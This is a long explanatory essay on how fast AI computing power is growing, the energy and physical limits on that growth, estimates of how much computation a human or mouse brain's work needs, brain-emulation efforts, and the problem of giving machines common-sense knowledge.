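Price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is a better guide than chip speed to how much computing power developers can afford. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 49% a year for AI chips sold since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI weights each operation by the length of the numbers involved, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

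Price-performance was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The trend over a longer period looks much the same. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so its price-performance is 37 times better.

Some gains in performance per dollar have little to do with technology. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips and could cut prices without improving them. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. That comparison favors Google, because the TPU's price is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. Competition could therefore keep prices falling for a while after engineering progress slowed, but only until the margins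 were gone.

Energy efficiency improves more slowly than price. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's efficiency as 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. For whole data centres, including cooling and networking, Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency improved by 34% a year. The cooling was already efficient, so nearly all of the improvement came from the chips.

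Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 chip, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use around $3,000 of electricity in five years. Hardware could become ten times cheaper before the electricity cost as much as the chip. After that, energy efficiency would limit how cheap computing could get, even if chips kept getting cheaper.

### Getting more from each operation

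Developers also find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by improving the network's design or choosing better training text. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If the compute needed falls to a third, the effect is much the same as having three times as many chips.

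Nobody has measured it precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. They first used the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, in its Llama series. That gave k = 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

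The range is so wide because the calculation divides by k. The central estimates are fivefold and fourfold for the first two Llama generations but twentyfold for Llama 3.1. The researchers do not know why, though they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. If their central estimate is right, better methods would raise C by 0.3 a year with no growth in compute. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 1.05 on the scale, would take about three and a half years, compared with two at the recent pace.

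However, algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model and removed the improvements one at a time. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they made the model only 7.9 times more efficient.

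The most important efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run. Around 2017, developers switched from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word after another, to the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of 2023 training runs and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

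The largest model tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a commercial system, so applying the result to commercial systems is a long extrapolation. If it holds, a freeze in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, because the most valuable discoveries mainly help people who keep building larger models. It would be a mistake to assume that the sixfold yearly gain would continue if compute stopped growing.

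### When the growth runs out

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. A developer who starts a long run is stuck with the methods and chips of the starting date, while a competitor who waits can use better ones. Suppose that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g and that a model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of length T gets T years of work from technology that is T years old by the end, so its value is proportional to

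T × exp(−gT),

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is the logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest language models to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the central estimate, longer runs can add only about another fifth to training compute after October 2026.

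If chips stopped improving, this ceiling would rise a little. With methods still improving threefold a year, the best length would be about eleven months.

Spending could keep growing for longer. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has grown 1.9-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues, from about $200 million in 2019 to $7 billion in March 2025. If the trend continued, the leading machine would cost $200 billion in 2030 and as much as the whole world now produces in a year by 2040, so the trend must break before then.

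There are already signs of financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. But AI developers keep finding money for computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

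Growth has eased since its peak. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It is unclear whether the rate is still falling.

Electricity sets a firmer limit, because building power stations takes years. The power needed by the leading AI supercomputer has doubled every year, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to reach 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. No industrial site has ever used that much. Developers can delay the problem by spreading one training run over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed.

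The world's electricity supply limits how many times AI's power consumption can double. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If a site that draws 1 gigawatt, about the size of the largest in 2026, doubled its consumption every year, it would draw 1,024 gigawatts after ten years and 4,096 after twelve, more than the world's entire output. AI as a whole has fewer doublings left. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the consumption of AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, which leaves between eight and nine doublings before they would use all the world's electricity.

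If AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, raising its limit tenfold, for example with better chips, would delay reaching that limit by only two and a half years. If every power station supplied AI and every chip were 200 times as efficient as an H100, which is about as good as Ho and colleagues think conventional chips can get, the world would have roughly 70,000 times the AI computing power of January 2026. Growth at the same rate would reach that level in about twelve years.

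Computing power therefore cannot keep growing at its recent pace even until the middle of the century. By about 2040 at the latest, growth has to slow to the rate at which people build power stations and improve chips. Computing power can still increase greatly before then, but whether that is enough for machines as smart as animals or humans depends on how much computing a brain's work needs.

### The least energy an operation can use

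Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where kT is the same thermal energy as in the formula for leakage. A bit that may be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. The disorder that the bit loses has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but their other uncertainties are far larger than the difference.)

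An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. This ratio overstates the chip's inefficiency because each operation erases many bits. An AND gate, for instance, takes in two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. A multiplier contains hundreds or thousands of such gates.

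Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 suggest that roughly 5,000 transistors switch for each 16-bit operation. If each switch erased one bit, the operation would need at least about 1.4 × 10^-17 joules, and the chip would be using about 50,000 times that much.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the need for reliability. Kumar's formula for leakage implies that heat would carry an electron over a transistor's energy barrier half the time if the barrier were only kT ln 2 high. Chips with billions of transistors need errors to be extremely rare, so the barrier has to be perhaps 10 to 100 times higher. Charging the wires takes more energy still.

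Ho and colleagues think conventional chips could become 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, reaching about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. Their estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement is probably between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps improving by 34% to 40% a year, as it has in recent AI hardware, chips would reach the estimated maximum by about 2040, a few years sooner than at the slower pace of chips in general. Even then, each operation would use more than a million times Landauer's limit for erasing a single bit.

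The estimate covers digital chips that keep memory separate from processing, represent data as electric charge and discard that charge after use. A chip that lacked one of these features might do better. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms (2016)* describes reversible computing, the only known way past Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it erases nothing. It also moves charge gently in and out of the transistors so that the power supply can recover most of it. No known law sets a minimum energy for such a computer. But gentle switching is slow and the extra information takes up space, so saving energy this way requires much more hardware.

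### The replacements for silicon

As of 2026, none of the "very speculative designs" that Kaku listed in the 1990s does a significant share of AI computing. The reasons differ from design to design, and some designs have much better prospects than others.

Optical fibres already carry data between the machines in every large data centre. Computing with light is harder because beams of light pass through each other without interacting. An optical chip can multiply and add efficiently, but electronics generally handle memory and the other steps of a neural network, and each conversion between light and electricity uses energy. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described in Nature a processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the efficiency of an H100.

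Quantum computers, which Kaku still named in 2023 as the next stage, can solve particular kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than conventional computers, but they do not speed up computing in general. Google showed in 2024, with its 105-qubit Willow chip, that adding more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) to an error-correcting group could make errors rarer, which is essential for building a large machine. But training a neural network means doing simple arithmetic on enormous quantities of ordinary data, and nobody has shown a quantum computer doing that faster than conventional chips, so quantum computing is a weak candidate for the purpose Kaku had in mind.

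DNA has an advantage in energy efficiency. When Leonard Adleman did the first DNA computation in 1994, he estimated that a joule could in principle power 2 × 10^19 operations, which is within about a factor of 20 of Landauer's limit. But he needed about a week of laboratory work to find a route through a network of seven points. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech built a circuit from 130 DNA strands that took several hours to calculate the square roots of four-bit numbers. Chemistry is too slow for this kind of work, though DNA may be useful for storing data or for computing inside cells.

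Computers made from single molecules would be hard to assemble. Laboratories have made individual molecular transistors and single-electron devices, but no one has come close to making the billions that a processor needs, all wired correctly and behaving alike.

Analog chips look more promising because they reduce the need to move data. They store each of a neural network's numbers as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory element. Applying a voltage to the element produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, which performs a multiplication, and joining the wires adds the currents. The stored number never has to leave the memory. In 2023 IBM reported an analog chip with 35 million memory elements that recognised speech at up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. The difficulties are noise, values that drift over time and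 the energy spent converting signals to and from digital form. Large language models also have hundreds of billions of numbers, and training changes them constantly, which these memory elements handle badly.

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells by sending a pulse only when something changes, so idle parts use little power. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel claims it performs more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about five times the H100's peak. But that figure is for networks in which most connections are missing, and the leading AI models don't run on neuromorphic chips.

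Analog and neuromorphic chips could plausibly make trained models several times cheaper to run, especially in robots and phones, where power is scarce. But a fivefold gain would equal less than two years of growth in computing power at the recent pace. To sustain that growth past 2040, a replacement for today's chips would have to be hundreds of times more efficient and in mass production by then. Even the FinFET, which only changed the shape of the silicon transistor, took more than a decade to get from the laboratory to the market.

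## How much computing power a brain's work needs

Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work, assuming it had the right program. They can't measure the brain's speed in FLOP/s directly, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the published estimates and consulted more than 30 experts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the work requires more than 10^21. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

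These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough to do a brain's work, based on how much the brain itself seems to use. A better design might need far less.

### Counting the signals between nerve cells

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends signals by firing. A brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down its output fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. If the voltage gets high enough, the receiving neuron fires too. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

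operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith uses an average of only 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. According to a 2003 calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed rates of 10 or 100 spikes per second, which is a large part of why they were higher.

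The last number is the most debatable. If a spike only changes a voltage, a computer can represent it with one addition. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations allows for a synapse's gradual response, which one researcher puts at 40 operations, and for things neuroscientists may have missed. The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Middle values (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 operations) give about 10^15 FLOP/s.

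The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron, updated a thousand times a second, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, or between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15 for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^17 for the whole brain. Both estimates fall within Carlsmith's range.

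### Scaling up from the retina

Instead of counting synapses, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for nervous tissue whose job he could already program a computer to do. He chose the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. He makes this argument in *Robots, After All* (2003) and again in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008).

The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that one such detection takes at least 100 computer instructions, so the retina's work takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much. Scaling up by weight gives a little under 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

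Scaling Moravec's figure for the retina up to the whole brain assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement. More recent artificial networks that predict how the retina's output cells fire need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, according to Carlsmith. For a million output cells, that is at least 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this by weight gives nearly 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats these higher numbers as weak evidence, since a network built to imitate cells closely may do much unnecessary computing.

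Language models allow a rough check that Moravec could not make. A model does about two operations with each of its adjustable numbers for every word or piece of a word it writes. A model with 500 billion of these numbers that writes 50 pieces a second therefore needs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is evidence only about work with text, but it suggests that at least some of what people do with their brains doesn't require more computing power than Carlsmith's range.

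### Simulating the tissue in detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain, rather than just match its abilities. Their estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, depend almost entirely on the level of detail. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, one with individual spikes 10^18, one with the cell's chemistry 10^25, and one with the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation guessed that the necessary level of detail lay between spikes and chemistry, but people who attend such workshops are not a random sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith also suspects that the figure for spikes is inconsistent with the method used for the others.

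Detail might matter because a single neuron could be a more powerful computer than estimates based on counting synapses allow for. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers of 128 channels each, and running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so this receptor seems to cause most of the difficulty.

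Carlsmith has several reasons for not accepting the larger number. A smaller network might work as well, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought this likely. They also tried to predict voltage and the exact timing of spikes, which may be more precision than a brain uses, since brains tolerate considerable noise. And predicting a system can take more computing than the system itself does, as when forecasters use a supercomputer to predict a hurricane.

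Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a more general argument. A neuron collects its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch may process its own inputs before passing on the result. If a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and then applies one final step of 10 operations, it performs 1,010 operations in total. Giving it ten branches, each with its own processing step, raises the total only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, so the total rises at most about elevenfold.

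The argument has a gap, because it counts one operation for every input at every moment, whereas the synapse estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If the program has to update the dendritic branches every millisecond, even when no spike arrives, they could multiply the computation needed by 100 or more. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model neurons' firing.

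### A person, a mouse and a chip

An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so it makes a convenient unit.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for a human brain | H100s with that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Kaku, 1990s (one operation per byte) | 5 × 10^14 | 0.5 |
| Carlsmith, from synapses | 10^13–10^17 | 0.01–100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10^18 | 1,000 |
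| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The largest AI data centre of May 2026 has computing power equal to 760,000 H100s. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough arithmetic for 760,000 human brains, and at the top of his range it is enough for 7,600. On the estimate from Beniaguev's network, it is not enough for even one.

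Counting one operation for each of Kaku's 500 trillion bytes is reasonable, because Carlsmith guesses that one-byte numbers are precise enough for synapses. Kaku's later figure of 10^16 calculations per second, from *Physics of the Future*, also falls within Carlsmith's range. So Kaku's caution about thinking machines didn't come from an unusually high estimate of the brain's speed.

He misjudged when chips would reach it. In The Independent he gave 2050, but the H100 reached it in 2022. His own doubling time of 18 months also implies a much earlier date. Moravec reports that robot researchers had computers running at about 10^9 instructions per second by the end of the 1990s. Getting from there to 5 × 10^14 takes 19 doublings, which would have taken until the late 2020s.

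A mouse has about 71 million neurons, about 1/1,200 as many as a human. Scaling Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain by that ratio gives roughly 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, with a range from 10^10 to 10^14. At the central estimate, an H100 GPU is fast enough to match about a thousand mouse brains.

The estimate assumes that a mouse neuron does as much computation as a human one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, calculate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundred times that estimate, because they allow 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. One chip is still fast enough to meet this higher figure.

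### Memory, energy and whether operations are the right unit

Besides being fast enough, the chip also needs enough memory to store the strengths of the synapses. At one byte per synapse, a human brain needs 100 to 1,000 trillion bytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 billion bytes of memory, so storage alone would take about 350 to 3,500 of these chips. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections in his simulation on the scale of the human brain. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated them all at every step.

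The chips also have to send spikes to one another quickly enough. For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing speed. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven Blackwell Ultras. At the same amount of memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 chips. That is many more chips than the FLOP/s alone would require, but still a small fraction of the number in the largest data centre.

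The brain uses about 20 watts. At the H100's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 700 watts, 35 times as much. People often cite the brain's low power use as a sign that machines are nowhere near matching the brain. The gap matters for a battery-powered robot, but 700 watts is less than an electric kettle uses. If conventional chips become 200 times more efficient, as Ho and colleagues think possible, the same work would take less than 4 watts.

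The brain's 20 watts also suggest an upper limit on the computing power its work needs. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's minimum), so 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. (Sandberg's published figure is about twice that, because he uses a lower value for the minimum.) If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, the brain's work needs at most about 10^22 FLOP/s, which would rule out the need to simulate chemistry and molecules. This isn't a proof, because a computer might need many operations to imitate one physical event, and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to reversible operations. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this upper limit.

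A more basic doubt is whether FLOP/s is a sensible unit for a brain. Asking how many FLOP/s a brain is "equivalent" to is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking how many operations would be enough to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, which has an answer even if nothing inside the brain resembles a multiplication. But finding the answer requires knowing what the brain's circuits do, and neuroscientists don't know this for most of them. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the usual methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not show how the chip processed information.

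### Running a mind and producing one

All of these figures are for running a finished mind. A developer must first create one, which with neural networks means running the network repeatedly on examples and adjusting it each time. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

The obvious measure of the computing needed to produce a human mind is how much a brain does while it grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform roughly 10^24 operations in thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. Training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, around twenty times as many, and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, around five hundred times as many. Even with a brain at the top of Carlsmith's range, Grok 4's training took about five times as many operations as the brain would perform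 in thirty years. Only the much higher estimates of the brain's computing power put the brain's total above Grok 4's. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, thirty years would take nearly 4,000 times as many operations as Grok 4's training.

If Carlsmith is about right, developers have used far more computing than a person uses in growing up, and they still don't have a machine that can do everything a person can. Part of the explanation may be that evolution has already settled how a newborn's brain is laid out, how it learns and what it pays attention to. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, so it can't list the strengths of 10^14 synapses. Even so, it took evolution an enormous amount of trial and error to produce that genome.

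A rough calculation gives the total computation done by animal nervous systems since they appeared about 550 million years ago, or 1.7 × 10^16 seconds. If 10^20 animals were alive at any time, each with the 300 or so neurons of a tiny worm, and each neuron performed about 12,000 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, the total is 6 × 10^42 operations. That is around 10^16 times the training compute of Grok 4. The number of animals is a guess, but the total would still be enormous if it were a thousand times smaller. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach the total in about 27 years, but the electricity supply will end growth at that pace well before then.

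Developers probably need to repeat only a tiny part of evolution's computation. Nearly all of those operations went into the everyday lives of worms and insects rather than into testing better brains. Training also changes each number in a network in the direction that reduces the network's errors, whereas mutations are random. And developers can start from human writing, which records much of what people have already worked out. The computation in a lifetime is therefore probably too low an estimate and evolution's much too high, but that leaves a range of more than 18 powers of ten. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based a forecasting model on estimates of this kind.

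Moravec instead based his forecast on the pace of evolution. He estimated that evolution took 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and that robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take engineers 35 years from 2003, or until 2038. This assumes that whatever took evolution longest is also hardest to engineer. That's a poor assumption, because machines could play chess long before they could walk across a room.

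### Why cheap computing has not produced a mechanical mouse

The computing power a mouse's brain needs has been cheap for a long time. In 2020 a chip that did 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so the 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse cost about $100. Graphics cards for home computers had reached 10^12 FLOP/s by about 2008, the year of Kaku's sentence. An H100 could do all the operations of a mouse's brain over its two-year life in less than a day. Yet no robot can find its way, feed itself and avoid danger in an unfamiliar building as a mouse does.

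Moravec wrote in Scientific American that if computing power is what counts, robots will match one animal after another as computers get faster. Otherwise, he wrote, some animal skills will remain out of reach even after robots have enough power to match the whole brain. He expected mouselike robots at 10^11 instructions per second, and robots with the minds of lizards perhaps as early as 2010. An H100 is about ten thousand times faster than his figure for the mouse, so by his test, the results so far count against the idea that hardware was the only obstacle.

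Hardware could still be to blame if the estimate for the mouse is too low. If every neuron needs a network like Beniaguev's, a mouse takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,400 H100s. At $30,000 each, those would cost over $40 million, so computing for a mouse would never have been cheap. But Carlsmith has good reasons to doubt this higher estimate.

Another explanation is that few people had both the computers and a reason to try. Moravec writes that robot researchers worked with about a million instructions per second throughout the 1970s and 1980s, although much faster machines existed. A supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour, while a robot could at best replace a driver who earned perhaps $10 an hour. But this can't explain much after about 2010, when fast chips were cheap.

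The more serious reply is that a program that needs little computing power to run may still need a lot to find. Mice and people share most of their evolutionary history, so a mouse's brain took nearly as much evolutionary search to produce as a human's. More computing power lets developers train larger networks and try more designs, so a shortage of it could have delayed the mechanical mouse even though any laptop-sized machine could have run the finished program. Fast enough hardware was not sufficient without the program, which agrees with Kaku's 2011 point that speed is not intelligence.

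### Copying brains directly

Copying a brain would avoid the search, because evolution has already done it. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up the details. An emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

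The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether a lack of computing power is holding back brain emulation. Even by Beniaguev's estimate of the computing power each neuron needs, one H100 could simulate the 300-neuron nervous systems of more than a hundred worms. Biologists pieced together the 1986 wiring diagram from five animals. They have since mapped about ten more worms and found that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between individuals.

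OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls. Signals pass from its nerves to its body but not back, and it can't learn or follow a scent. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals pass both ways. Its 136 simulated neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food as real worms do. But it leaves out more than half of a real worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviour. Its builders checked only five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings of single cells and inferred the properties of the rest.

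Neither model includes neuropeptides, chemical messengers that spread between cells without synapses. The worm has more than 300 of them, and they appear to matter a great deal. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram. That counts against jlcarroll's view that all we lack is a good model of the single nerve cell, because even perfect models of every cell, connected according to the diagram, would leave out these signals.

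The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have mapped the full brain of an adult female and the entire central nervous system of a male. Models built from these maps correctly predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but gives little information about the molecules that determine the strength and speed of those connections, and the models still mostly leave out chemical messengers. The models reproduce particular circuits, but nobody has yet built a virtual fly that behaves like a real one.

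A complete map of a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 0.2% of the brain. A human sample of the same size is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting tracing errors by hand another $7–21 billion, according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Automatic tracing has improved so much since then that Zanichelli and colleagues expect correction to cost about as much as imaging.

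In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and calculates the voltage in many separate parts of each neuron (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*). Fugaku took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

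If the run used all of Fugaku at its full speed of 4 × 10^17 operations per second, each simulated second took about 10^19 operations. Real programs run well below full speed, so the true number is lower. Carlsmith's central estimate for the same number of neurons is about 10^11 operations per second. Simulating this much detail may therefore take up to a hundred million times more operations than the brain's work is likely to need.

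The simulation also did not behave like a mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the work with the Allen Institute, called it "only the first step". It covers the cortex, which holds only about a seventh of a mouse's neurons, and the researchers showed it in a resting state. They designed it using databases of cell types and of connections between regions, because nobody has a complete map of any one mouse's synapses.

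Zanichelli and colleagues consider a shortage of data the most fundamental obstacle. No one has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm, where the best recordings cover about half. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting for nine times as long would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

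The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Kaku expected reverse engineering the brain to take somewhat longer, until late in the century. Earlier projects give reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union later put roughly €1 billion into the related Human Brain Project. They produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

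## The common-sense problem and the attempt to write the knowledge down

Nobody can yet copy a brain, so a machine has to get its everyday knowledge another way. For several decades the main plan was for people to write that knowledge down. A short children's story shows why this is difficult. Jack has invited Mary to his party, and she wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing.

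A reader knows at once that Mary has a problem, but only by supplying facts that the story leaves out:

- The party is probably for Jack's birthday, and guests bring presents to birthday parties.
- A present should be something that the other person will like.
- Mary would have to buy the kite, which costs money.
- Children keep coins in piggy banks, and coins rattle.
- Silence means that the bank is empty, so Mary can't buy the kite.

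Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, uses a version of this story in *Common Sense* (2005) to argue that such facts stay "between the lines". He points out that people hardly ever write them down, because their readers already know them.

A machine needs an enormous number of these facts, and nearly all of them have exceptions. For example, banknotes don't rattle, and neither do coins if the bank is crammed full. The machine also has to pick out the few facts that matter. Readers know that kites need wind and that real pigs grunt, but they don't think of either fact while reading about Mary. Quantity, exceptions and relevance are separate problems, and progress on one may not help with the others.

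### How much a person knows

Minsky thinks common sense takes less knowledge than most people would guess. A person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other things, and hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of objects. That makes perhaps a million items in each area of life. It is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred, so he concludes that a machine might need only "a few dozen millions of items of knowledge".

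He supports this with a 1986 finding by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, whose subjects never learned faster than about two bits a second over any long period, whatever the material. Minsky calculates that a lifetime of learning at that rate comes to about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. Storing the strengths of a human brain's synapses would take at least 200,000 times as much space. Skills such as seeing and walking may account for much of the difference, and Minsky concedes that nobody has a good way to measure how much information they involve. But if his estimate is even roughly right for facts, computers have had room to store a lifetime's worth since the 1990s.

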